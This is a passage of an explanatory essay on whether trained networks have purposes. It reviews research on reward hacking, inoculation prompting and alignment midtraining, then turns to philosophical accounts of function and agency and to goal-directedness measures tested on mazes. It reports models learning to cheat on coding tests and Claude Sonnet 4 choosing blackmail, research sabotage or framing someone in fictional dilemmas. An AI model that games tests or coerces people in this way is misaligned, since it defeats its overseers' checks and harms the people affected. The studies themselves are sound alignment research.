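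In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both of Anthropic's effects with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so a genuine solution would fail. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat, even though they had learned to cheat themselves.

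Jose and Stastny then put the favourable account of cheating in an earlier stage of training instead of the prompt. They generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. One retold the CoastRunners boat story as the beginning of a success. The model expressed this view in its answers, defended it in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than cheating models not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

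The documents and the inoculation prompts gave cheating much the same innocent purpose but had opposite effects, so a prediction based only on that stated purpose would have been wrong about one of them.

A second set of documents did influence later learning as intended. These documents described reward hackers as people who prefer consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. A model trained on them gave more consequentialist answers once it had learned to cheat, while learning to cheat without them had no such effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association where pretraining left none, but that documents at this scale do not easily override the existing association between cheating and bad character. They admit that the distinction is rough, since the first set was also meant to add a new link between cheating and helpfulness.

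### Reasons compared with examples

The experiments discussed so far stated the purpose in the prompt or in separate documents. Developers can also put reasons into the responses, where the loss applies to them directly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this on Claude Sonnet 4. Their tests placed the model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the responses also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

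The reasons also carried over from one kind of situation to another. In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on three million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice improved the test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and it gave better results on a wider assessment of misaligned behaviour. As a final step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the written principles that Anthropic calls its constitution. This step was essential, and without it the misalignment rate was 19%.

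This is the best evidence that a model learns more from actions with reasons than from actions alone, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of purpose. To get the reasons, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions about honesty, transparency and deference to humans, then removed those instructions before training, so the responses may have differed in more than their reasons. A stricter test would pair the same good actions with equally long explanations that had nothing to do with ethics.

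A related comparison by Dubiński and colleagues shows why such a control matters. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers with an inoculation prompt. When that prompt appeared again in testing, 18.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Training on the reasoning and answers of a model that reasoned first reduced this to 3.1%. Training on the same answers with the reasoning deleted still reduced it to 6.3%, so most of the improvement did not depend on having the reasoning in the training text.

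Other results suggest that learning from reasons or principles can generalise, but they do not show that it works better than learning from examples. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about whichever principles they are given. On principles absent from training, judges preferred the trained models' responses to those of models that only had the principles in their prompt in 82.5 to 94.7% of comparisons. The advantage extended to medicine and finance, but the main baselines were prompting methods, not training on good examples. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved dozens of measures, including some outside the training domains. Teaching reasons may therefore be only one way to get broad generalisation.

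Training on documents about good behaviour has worked less consistently. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and the benefits of such training persisted through reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found in March 2026 that the effects of a different collection faded. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well and another on 230,000 about AIs that chose badly. The documents included each AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative. The models differed as expected on questions similar to the documents. In realistic conversations, both usually behaved about equally well, and slightly better than a model trained on neither collection. On one benchmark, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained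 on documents about good AIs.

### The same examples with different motives

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment much closer to the case of the mouse that could be seeking the cheese or the corner. Its models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The researchers first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-allocation charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers then trained all the models on the same 8,192 examples, in which both motives led to the same choice.

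When Baines and colleagues tested GLM-4.5-Air on cases where the two motives favored different choices, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The other model chose the more profitable crew 92% of the time. Someone who knew only which motive each set of documents described could have predicted both results, even though the final examples were identical. This is a real success for the defender, although many of the documents contained worked examples as well as descriptions.

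That success was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. The sceptic can explain that so few examples mattered because the other 98% fit both motives equally well, so the 164 exceptions were the only fine-tuning examples that could separate them. Exceptions also began to have an effect at similarly low rates in the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

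After those 164 examples, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, another model quoted charter phrases in its reasoning but still chose the cheaper crew. A model can therefore retain a statement of purpose without acting on it.

Descriptions alone also did little for rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses in fine-tuning. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter and 19% of the time if it had not. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone following them.

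### Purpose or association

A rival explanation can account for many of these results without giving purpose a special role. During pretraining, a model learns which behaviours tend to go with which kinds of author or character. A training example then makes some characters more likely, and the model picks up those characters' other habits. Kutasov and colleagues favour this sort of explanation for blackmail, suggesting that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it has read about AIs in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

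The defender can reply that the characters are collections of purposes. Insecure code and dangerous medical advice share few words, and an intention to harm connects them. Without the idea of malice, it would be hard to predict which behaviours belong to the same character. This is a fair point about description. People act for reasons and write about what they do, so the associations in their writing often follow their purposes.

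The two explanations can be tested where associations and purposes differ. Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on popular tastes did not. An association between odd tastes and unpleasant characters might lead us to expect the misalignment, but the purpose of the answers gives no reason to expect it, because nobody means harm by liking bad recorder music.

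They also taught a small model to write in capitals when its prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish. The Bob prompt reduced how much Spanish the model learned about as well as a direct statement about Spanish did, although Bob had no purpose or history outside the experiment. The Alice prompt worked less well against capitals. So an arbitrary association can be enough for inoculation, but how well it works is hard to predict.

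Another test is to reverse a sentence's meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models to link misbehaviour with an invented word. Prompts containing the word often brought the misbehaviour back, even when they negated the word. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern after training GPT-4.1 to give answers matching Hitler's biography, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Some models later called themselves Hitler when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". If they had learned the instruction's purpose, the word "never" should have prevented this.

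But models do more than match words. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal activity they produce in Qwen2.5 models. Similarity in this activity was a better predictor of which prompts would bring back a suppressed behaviour than similarity in wording or in a standard measure of meaning. Training conditions matter too. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers that it had written itself, the exact inoculation prompt still produced 11.6% misaligned answers, but a prompt with the opposite meaning produced none. Training on self-written answers helped Qwen3-32B much less, and the stated purpose does not explain this difference between the models.

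## Purpose as what a system was selected to do

A network can have a purpose that nobody wrote down, if training kept some part of it because of what that part did. Philosophers first worked out this idea for hearts and eyes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* traces the modern version to Larry Wright, who proposed in the 1970s that the function of a thing X is Z if two conditions hold:

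1. Z is a result of X's being there.
2. X is there because it does Z.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. This explanation refers to earlier hearts, whose pumping kept animals alive long enough to pass on the genes for hearts, so the cause still comes before the effect. Pumping blood is therefore a function of the heart. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise didn't help those earlier animals survive or reproduce, so it isn't a function.

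The first condition makes malfunction impossible. A heart that has stopped pumping doesn't meet it, so it has no function to fail at. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead base a thing's function on what selection favoured in earlier things of the same type. On their view, a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it.

The second condition is too broad. Butlin cites a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, in which gas leaks from a hose and poisons anyone who comes to repair it. The leak is there because it poisons people, but poisoning people is not its function. Butlin follows Nicholas Shea, who in 2018 listed particular processes that create functions instead of looking for one general formula. Shea's list includes natural selection and learning from feedback, neither of which produced the leak. He includes them because both build complex systems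 that bring about the same outcome in varied conditions.

If learning from feedback creates functions, so does training a network. But training resembles natural selection only loosely. In the one-parameter mouse, gradient descent raised w from 0 to 0.5 without first testing 0.5. It calculated how a small increase would change the loss, whereas natural selection acts only on effects that variants actually had. Reinforcement learning is closer because the mouse tries a move, and training makes that move more likely if cheese follows. Still, in both cases the weight has its value because of an effect on the score, which is the kind of explanation Wright had in mind.

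### From functions to agents

Having a function is not enough to make something an agent, as the heart shows. Fred Dretske thought that the missing ingredient was learning. For him, an output is an action when three things are true:

- An internal state of the system goes along with some feature of its surroundings.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because the state goes along with the feature.

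Suppose a bird tries pecking at red pellets and finds them tasty. Its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and learning connects that state to pecking. Pecking at red pellets is then an action because the bird learned this connection. The learning requirement excludes thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

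Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 model that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, also meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. For example, some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the label "panda" because of this correlation.

His amendment requires the learning process to be sensitive to instrumental value. This means that information about how outputs change later inputs influences the process, and that the process works to increase some kind of feedback over whole episodes. AlexNet's training doesn't meet this requirement, because the network's answer has no effect on which picture comes next, and gradient descent on labelled pictures would not take such an effect into account if there were one.

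DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games in 2015, passes this test. It estimates the total future score that each action will lead to and corrects the estimates by temporal-difference learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opening a door earns nothing but leads to a key worth 10 points. All the estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. On the first run, the estimate for taking the key rises to 5, while the estimate for opening the door stays at 0. On the second run, opening the door leads to a situation where the highest estimate is now 5, so the estimate for opening it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. If the alternative is to take 1 point and end the game, the estimate for that can never exceed 1. DQN now rates opening the door higher because it leads to the key.

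The amendment gives less obvious verdicts on other systems:

| System | Agent? | Butlin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Usually not | Its choices don't change the situation it faces next |
| Robot programmed to cross one particular maze | No | Its moves are useful steps, but it didn't learn them |
| DQN after its training has stopped | Yes | Its moves still result from the right kind of learning |

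Butlin distinguishes functions from goals on the same basis. Any part of a system that learning has stabilised can have a function. Only a whole system can have a goal, and only if it has learned which outputs lead to more reward over time.

### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Writing in 2022, when GPT-3 and PaLM were prominent language models, Butlin argues that such models are not agents after pretraining alone. During pretraining, the model predicts the next word of an existing text, so a wrong prediction doesn't change its next input. When people use the model, each word it produces becomes part of its input, and planning ahead would be useful. But the model had no chance to learn during pretraining that its outputs have this effect.

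Reinforcement learning changes the verdict, or at least the reasons for it. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, using human judgements. If a model writes a whole answer and then receives a reward for it, training can favour an early sentence because of what it makes possible later. The case is stronger when the model runs commands, reads the results and receives a reward only if its program passes the tests. Anthropic's coding models learned to cheat in training of roughly this kind. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, even calls reinforcement learning algorithms the basis for agency in artificial systems.

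On Butlin's account, some of a model's outputs can be actions while others are not. An output is an action only if the right kind of learning helps to explain it, and a system becomes an agent gradually as that learning explains more of its behaviour. If reinforcement learning shaped a model's skill at debugging but not at writing limericks, the model might therefore act when it debugs a program and only predict when it completes a limerick.

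### A copy that behaves identically

On Butlin's view, one system can be an agent while another that behaves identically is not, a surprising consequence that he accepts. Suppose a network controlling a simulated mouse learns by reinforcement to find cheese. We record what it does in every situation, then train a second network on the record by supervised learning until it makes the same move in every case. Butlin's view implies that the first network is an agent and the second is not.

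This verdict depends on the exact form of Butlin's amendment. The imitator learned its behaviour, so it meets Dretske's condition. Its moves also have instrumental value in a sense, since they are in the record because they led the first mouse to cheese. But the imitator learned only by comparing each move with the recorded one, and it could have learned a record of random moves just as easily. Butlin says that, for the imitator, talk of instrumental value would be "merely an interpretative gloss" on the function it learned to copy.

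The case is realistic, because developers often train one model on another's answers. It also raises a difficulty that Butlin doesn't discuss. If an engineer copies the first mouse's weights to a second computer, the copy is presumably an agent too, because its weights result from the original learning. But the imitator's weights also result from that learning, by way of the record. To count the copy as an agent but not the imitator, Butlin has to say that a file transfer preserves a history of learning while imitation starts a new one. That is defensible, since the imitator went through a second learning process and the copy didn't. But agency would then depend on how the behaviour got from one machine to the other, which seems a minor difference for it to depend on.

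One alternative is to define agency by what a system can do now. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes the essential property to be the ability to model what would happen if the agent acted in different ways. The imitator and the original would get the same verdict if both had that ability or both lacked it. Butlin thinks accounts that look only at present causes would struggle to explain why only one of AlexNet and DQN is an agent, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output.

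### What a history adds

A system's history sets its standard of success, and the two mice have different standards. Suppose that in one maze the first mouse takes a route of 17 steps when 15 would do, and the imitator copies it. The first mouse has made a mistake, because its learning favoured higher discounted reward and the longer route earns less. The imitator has succeeded, because its learning favoured matching the record, and it would have made a mistake by taking the shorter route.

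MacDermott and colleagues' standard makes the corner the corner-seeking mouse's goal, but by Butlin's standard its goal comes from the reward that shaped it. So by Butlin's standard, when the mouse runs past the cheese to an empty corner, it is failing at its goal rather than succeeding at a different one.

Each mouse's weights and inputs determine its outputs, whatever history produced the weights. History can still be useful evidence. If we had compared the imitator with the original in only a hundred mazes, knowing how each one learned might help us guess where they would behave differently in the next hundred. But that evidence would come from the record, the loss and the training procedure, all of which the sceptic already has.

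Philosophers test the historical view with Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment, in which particles in a swamp collide by accident and form a perfect replica of him. Swampman talks like Davidson and fools Davidson's friends, but he has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing. On the selection account, his heart pumps blood but doesn't have the function of pumping it, and on theories that derive meaning from such functions, he has no beliefs. Many people find these conclusions absurd, but Butlin accepts a similar one, that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

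Dretske tried to weaken the intuition with an example about a car. Suppose a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a molecule-for-molecule replica of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move. We may want to call the gauge broken, but nobody designed it to do anything, so there is nothing it fails to do. Another defence draws an analogy with water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical make-up would not be water. Likewise, if having a certain history is what makes something a heart, a thing could look exactly like a heart without being one.

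Critics reply that science should classify things by what they can cause, and Swampman's kidneys can cause everything that Davidson's can. But medicine needs a category that includes organs that don't work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this rule would count Swampman's kidneys while excluding the failed kidneys of people on dialysis.

Anyone can build a swamp-mouse if the network is small enough. If a random number generator happens to set w to 0.5, the result steers exactly like the mouse that reached 0.5 by training. The difference in history is irrelevant to an engineer who wants to predict where the mouse will go. It matters a great deal if the engineer finds w at −3 and asks whether something has gone wrong, because only the trained mouse has a record from which to tell which way w should have moved.

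Such standards could also come from how an organism maintains itself now, as Barandiaran and Rama propose in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. On their account, the heart's function is to pump because the rest of the body depends on pumping to keep going, and the heart depends on the rest of the body in turn. Swampman's heart would presumably pass this test straight away, but the trained mouse would not, since its channels do nothing to keep the computer running. This account avoids the odd verdict on Swampman, but without selection we lose the simplest reason for saying that parts of a trained network have functions at all.

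### Flies, black dots and cheese

Even if a system's history of selection determines its function, it may not do so precisely. Jerry Fodor's example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. In the frog's pond these are nearly always flies, so we can say that its visual system has the function of detecting flies or of detecting black dots. When an experimenter flicks a pellet past the frog and it snaps, it has made an error only if the function is to detect flies. Fodor argued that selection cannot determine which description is correct, because the frog eats the same number of flies on either one.

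The usual reply is that selection favours a trait for the properties that caused it to spread. Hearts spread because they pumped, not because they thumped, although the two always occurred together. This works for hearts but not for frogs, because frogs got fed by detecting dots, so both the look of the fly and its food value helped cause the frog's visual system to persist. Neander settles on the dots, because the frog's eye and brain respond to how a thing looks but cannot respond to how nutritious it is, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that the existing solutions all fail and offers another.

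Rosenberg (2012), in *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, accepts much of Fodor's argument but not his conclusions. He thinks nature never selects for anything. It only filters out what does badly, and whatever gets past the filter survives however we describe it. If a harmful gene sits beside a useful one on a chromosome, selection cannot remove it until a chance break separates the two. Fodor concluded that theories deriving meaning from selection must be wrong, and later that Darwin's theory was wrong too. Rosenberg concludes instead that the content of a frog's brain state is partly indeterminate, as is the content of human thoughts. He calls this indeterminacy "a fact of life for biological creatures like us".

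Rosenberg still allows some distinctions. Hemoglobin carries oxygen in blood, and it is also red. He says selection would have weeded out a version that carried oxygen badly, but not one that merely failed to look red. On this reading, a trait's function is whatever effect it needed to survive selection.

This gives a practical test for networks, and it is easier to apply to them than to animals, because we can't rerun the frog's evolution but we can run the code that rewarded the mouse on any maze. In the mouse's training mazes, cheese and corner went together, as flies and black dots do in the frog's pond. If we move the cheese out of the corner, the mouse would lose reward for missing the cheese but not for missing the empty corner. By Rosenberg's test, then, the function of the mouse's behaviour is to reach cheese.

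A follower of Fodor can object that those other mazes were never in the training set. In the training mazes, every update was the same whether we describe the mouse as reaching the cheese or the corner. Neander's test may even give the opposite answer, that the function of the part of the network that steers is to respond to the corner. If that part never responded to the cheese, training cannot have kept it for doing so. Training leaves much better records than evolution, but we can't use them to decide which of these tests to apply.

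The records can also reveal a function that the designers didn't intend. *Making AI Intelligible* describes an imaginary network called SmartCredit, which a bank trains on millions of old cases to reproduce the credit scores that human assessors gave. With other training data, the same network could have learned to judge people's politics or guess their favourite films. The loss compared SmartCredit's output only with the assessors' scores, so wherever the assessors were prejudiced, it did better by reproducing the prejudice than by judging the applicant correctly. Training therefore favoured agreement with the assessors, even though the bank would say that SmartCredit measures creditworthiness.

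### Predicting a language model from its training task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) has made the most direct use of selected purpose in machine learning. The researchers ask what training pushed language models to do, and look for traces of it in the models' mistakes. They call this a teleological approach, borrowed from biology and cognitive science. For example, Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later, so we would expect them to have good spatial memories. They do better on memory tests than scrub jays, relatives that depend much less on stored seeds.

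For a language model, the equivalent of the bird's way of life consists of the training task, the distribution of training examples, and the architecture. The task in pretraining is to predict the next word, and the examples come from the internet. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

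Decoding a cipher is such a task. If each letter has moved 13 places along the alphabet, moving it back always gives the right answer, however odd the sentence. But a system built to predict text may also weigh how plausible the answer is. Suppose the coded letters favour the correct sentence over a rival by 10 to 1, but the rival is 100 times more common in ordinary writing. A system that combines these odds will favour the rival by 10 to 1.

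GPT-4 behaved much as they predicted:

| Task | Accuracy in the likelier case | Accuracy in the less likely case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher (likely or unlikely answer) | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words (likely or unlikely answer) | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin (common or rare version) | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a sentence in a cipher (likely or unlikely input) | 21% | 11% |

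The errors were often fluent. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not planned from the beginning when the shift was 13, but with a shift of 12 it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12.

These figures are for GPT-4, which is now an old model. McCoy and colleagues also left out instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests, although they say a complete analysis should include it. In 2024 the same researchers tested o1, an OpenAI model optimised for reasoning before it answers. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate and needed less reasoning when the text was likely. The later training had weakened the effect of the earlier training but had not removed it.

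McCoy and colleagues call their method "teleological", but they state openly that the training task is the loss, the distribution is the data, and the architecture is part of the inductive bias. Their predictions would be the same if "training task" replaced "goal" throughout. The loss and a rough description of the data were enough to predict the errors, so talk of goals reduces to these terms when explaining the system's behavior as well as when specifying the system.

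Thinking about purpose, in the sense of what training had favoured, still helped to direct attention to the right facts, much as knowing that a bird stores seeds suggests testing its memory. Someone who thought of GPT-4 as a machine for answering questions, which is how people use it, would have had no reason to expect trouble with a shift of 12.

The same method is less informative about the corner-trained mouse. We can infer from it that moving the cheese may cause trouble, but not which way the mouse will then go.

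## Robustness to perturbation as a mark of goals

The simplest way to learn where the corner-trained mouse will go is to move the cheese and watch. The idea that we can discover a system's goal by disturbing it is older than machine learning. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces a founding paper on purpose in machines to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's attempt, during the Second World War, to build an anti-aircraft device that would predict where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived.

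In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final state. They admit that this is vague, so they reserve "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Such a system uses signals about the gap between its present state and the goal to reduce that gap, as a torpedo does when it homes in on a ship. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but it has no final state to move towards. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too quick for the snake to correct.

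The torpedo turns in response to signals reaching it now, so this account doesn't need causes that come after their effects. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that when scientists gave up such causes, they unfortunately gave up purpose too. They also pointed out that feedback can make a system miss its goal. If a machine overshoots and corrects too hard, each swing can be wider than the last. People with damage to the cerebellum show the same pattern when they lift a glass of water, spilling it as it nears the mouth.

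In 1977 the philosopher Ernest Nagel defended a broader version of this view, which Okasha summarises. For Nagel, goal-directed behaviour has two marks. It is plastic, meaning the system can reach the goal by different paths and from different starting points, and persistent, meaning the system adjusts when something pushes it off course. His standard example is the water content of human blood, which stays close to 90%. If we drink a lot, the kidneys remove water faster, and if we sweat, the muscles release more water into the blood.

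### A ball, a thermostat, a route and a plan

Few people would say that a ball in a bowl has a goal, but it has both of Nagel's marks of one. It reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side, and it returns there after a push.

Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables governing the system be able to vary independently. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau examines five versions of this condition and finds that none works. A pendulum on a rubber band doesn't seem to have a goal, yet it has two independent variables, gravity and the temperature that changes the band's length. Nor does a steel pendulum above a magnet seem to have one, though two independent forces pull it back to rest.

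In Nagel's final version, the structure of the system, and not just the laws of nature, must make the corrections match the disturbances. His example is the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that controls the speed of a steam engine. If we disconnect the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms in any position. Bedau replies that a bowl has a structure too, and that if we shatter it, a ball inside no longer returns to the bottom. He concludes that a purely descriptive account of goals cannot succeed, because having a goal involves something being good.

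A thermostat is a better candidate than the ball, since it compares the measured temperature with a set temperature and acts on the difference. If someone opens a window in winter, the heating stays on for longer. But if someone puts a candle under the sensor, the heating stays off and the room gets cold. The thermostat regulates the temperature of its sensor, which matched the temperature of the room only until the candle heated it.

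Suppose a mouse has memorised a route of ten moves to the cheese. If each move has a 20% chance of failing, the mouse completes the route 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. Another mouse has learned the best move for every square of the maze. When a move fails, it tries again, and it reaches the cheese after 12.5 attempted moves on average. A third mouse has an up-to-date map and plans a new path before each move.

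| System | Different starting point | New wall in the way | Target moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Succeeds | Gets stuck | Succeeds, if we tilt the bowl |
| Memorised route | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Best move for every square | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Planner with a current map | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The ball survives more of these disturbances than two of the mice do, so counting the disturbances a system survives is a poor way to rank systems by how goal-directed they are. The table also shows that robustness is always relative to a set of disturbances. As long as the walls and the cheese stay in place, nobody can tell the planner from the mouse that has a stored move for every square.

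### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers another way to distinguish the planner from the ball. He describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume each part does its job. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as having beliefs and desires and expect it to act sensibly on them. Dennett thinks we are justified in taking the intentional stance when it helps us predict the system's behaviour.

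Supposing that the ball wants to be as low as possible makes our predictions worse. We would expect it to climb over a small ridge to reach a deeper hollow on the other side, but a real ball stays where it is. Supposing that the planner wants to reach the cheese does help, because we can then predict that it will end up there without knowing anything about its program or which way it will turn first.

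In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues compared mechanical and intentional explanations of the paths that simulated agents took through small grids, allowing for how simple each explanation was. Their method classified running in circles as the behaviour of a device and walking straight to a particular area as the behaviour of an agent. This is sensible for the mouse that walks in circles, because although a loss can be made to fit its behaviour, describing the circle is a simpler way to predict it.

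### Measuring goal-directedness in nats

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They compare a policy π with a family of model agents that all pursue the same utility function (a score for outcomes) but differ in competence. When we know the utility function, the measure in a maze is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

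Here d is the decision the real agent makes in situation s, n is the number of options in that situation, and π_β(d | s) is the probability that the model agent would make the same decision. The sum is over all decisions in a run, and E averages over the real agent's behaviour. The number β sets the model agent's competence. MEG therefore measures how much better the best model agent predicts the behaviour than random guessing does.

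For a mouse with the cheese on its left or right, let the utility be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model mouse then moves towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

This is the most random policy that achieves a given average utility, so it builds in no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. When β is 0, the model mouse picks a side at random. As β grows, it goes to the cheese more reliably.

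Suppose the real mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model has β = ln 2, which also gives an 80% probability of moving towards the cheese. Its average log probability for the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

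MacDermott and colleagues interpret these scores as amounts of evidence. Each run of the perfect mouse doubles the odds that it is pursuing the cheese rather than moving at random, because e^0.69 is 2. Ten runs raise the odds by a factor of 1,024, compared with about 7 for ten typical runs of the 80% mouse. The scale of the utility function doesn't affect the score, because if we double every utility, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same.

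### Avoiding the cheese and turning left

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the best model for it, with a β of minus infinity, predicts every move. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and defend it by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a level of performance is to be an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can give a negative sign to agents that do worse than chance. With that correction, the measure separates seeking from avoiding.

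A memorised response causes more trouble. Suppose a mouse always turns left. If we test it only with the cheese on the left, it gets the cheese every time and scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that looks for the cheese. If we put the cheese on either side at random, it finds the cheese half the time. No value of β then predicts its moves better than guessing, so its score falls to 0. If we always put the cheese on the right, it misses every time and its score rises to 0.69 again. The same mouse therefore looks like a cheese-seeker, a random walker or a cheese-avoider, depending on where we put the cheese.

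MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on the test conditions among the limitations of MEG, and suggest that changing the environment could separate true goals from ones that merely happened to fit. Such a test would measure Nagel's persistence numerically. For the corner-trained mouse, the scores for "cheese" and "corner" are identical until the cheese is moved.

The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. If the utility function can refer to the mouse's own moves, every mouse with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score, including the one that walks in circles. MEG avoids this result only because its user can leave the moves out and ask about something they affect, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

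### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) disturbed a much more complicated system in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through mazes to a goal square. The model received the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and had six wall densities. They generated ten mazes for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times in each, stopping any run that reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest path.

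The model did worse in harder mazes. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97% in the smallest mazes to 79% in the largest, and from 100% in mazes without walls to 67% at the highest wall density.

The researchers then changed each maze in four ways that preserve its difficulty: they reflected it, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it across its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference on any measure. This counts against the model having any strong habit such as moving right or heading for a particular corner, as the mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained did. Memorised routes were already an unlikely explanation for the model's success, because the mazes were random.

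In other tests, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched a key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its non-optimal moves in these mazes, 75% were towards the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in identical mazes without the key.

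Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and didn't always suppress the association. The hypothesis that it wants to reach the goal square predicts most of its moves but not these detours. Someone who knew how often keys matter in the stories and games people write about could have guessed that the detours would occur, so here the training data explain behavior that the stated purpose does not.

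Hiding most of the maze did far more damage, although it changed only the information available to the model and not the goal. In these preliminary tests, the researchers revealed squares only when the model came within three squares of them with no wall in between. GPT-OSS-20B then retraced its steps, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, made the same mistakes except for running into walls. Both models' reasoning focused on the next step and largely ignored past moves.

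### Lack of skill or lack of a goal

A model that fails in a half-hidden maze may have no goal, or it may be trying to reach the goal square and lack the skill. A robustness test alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

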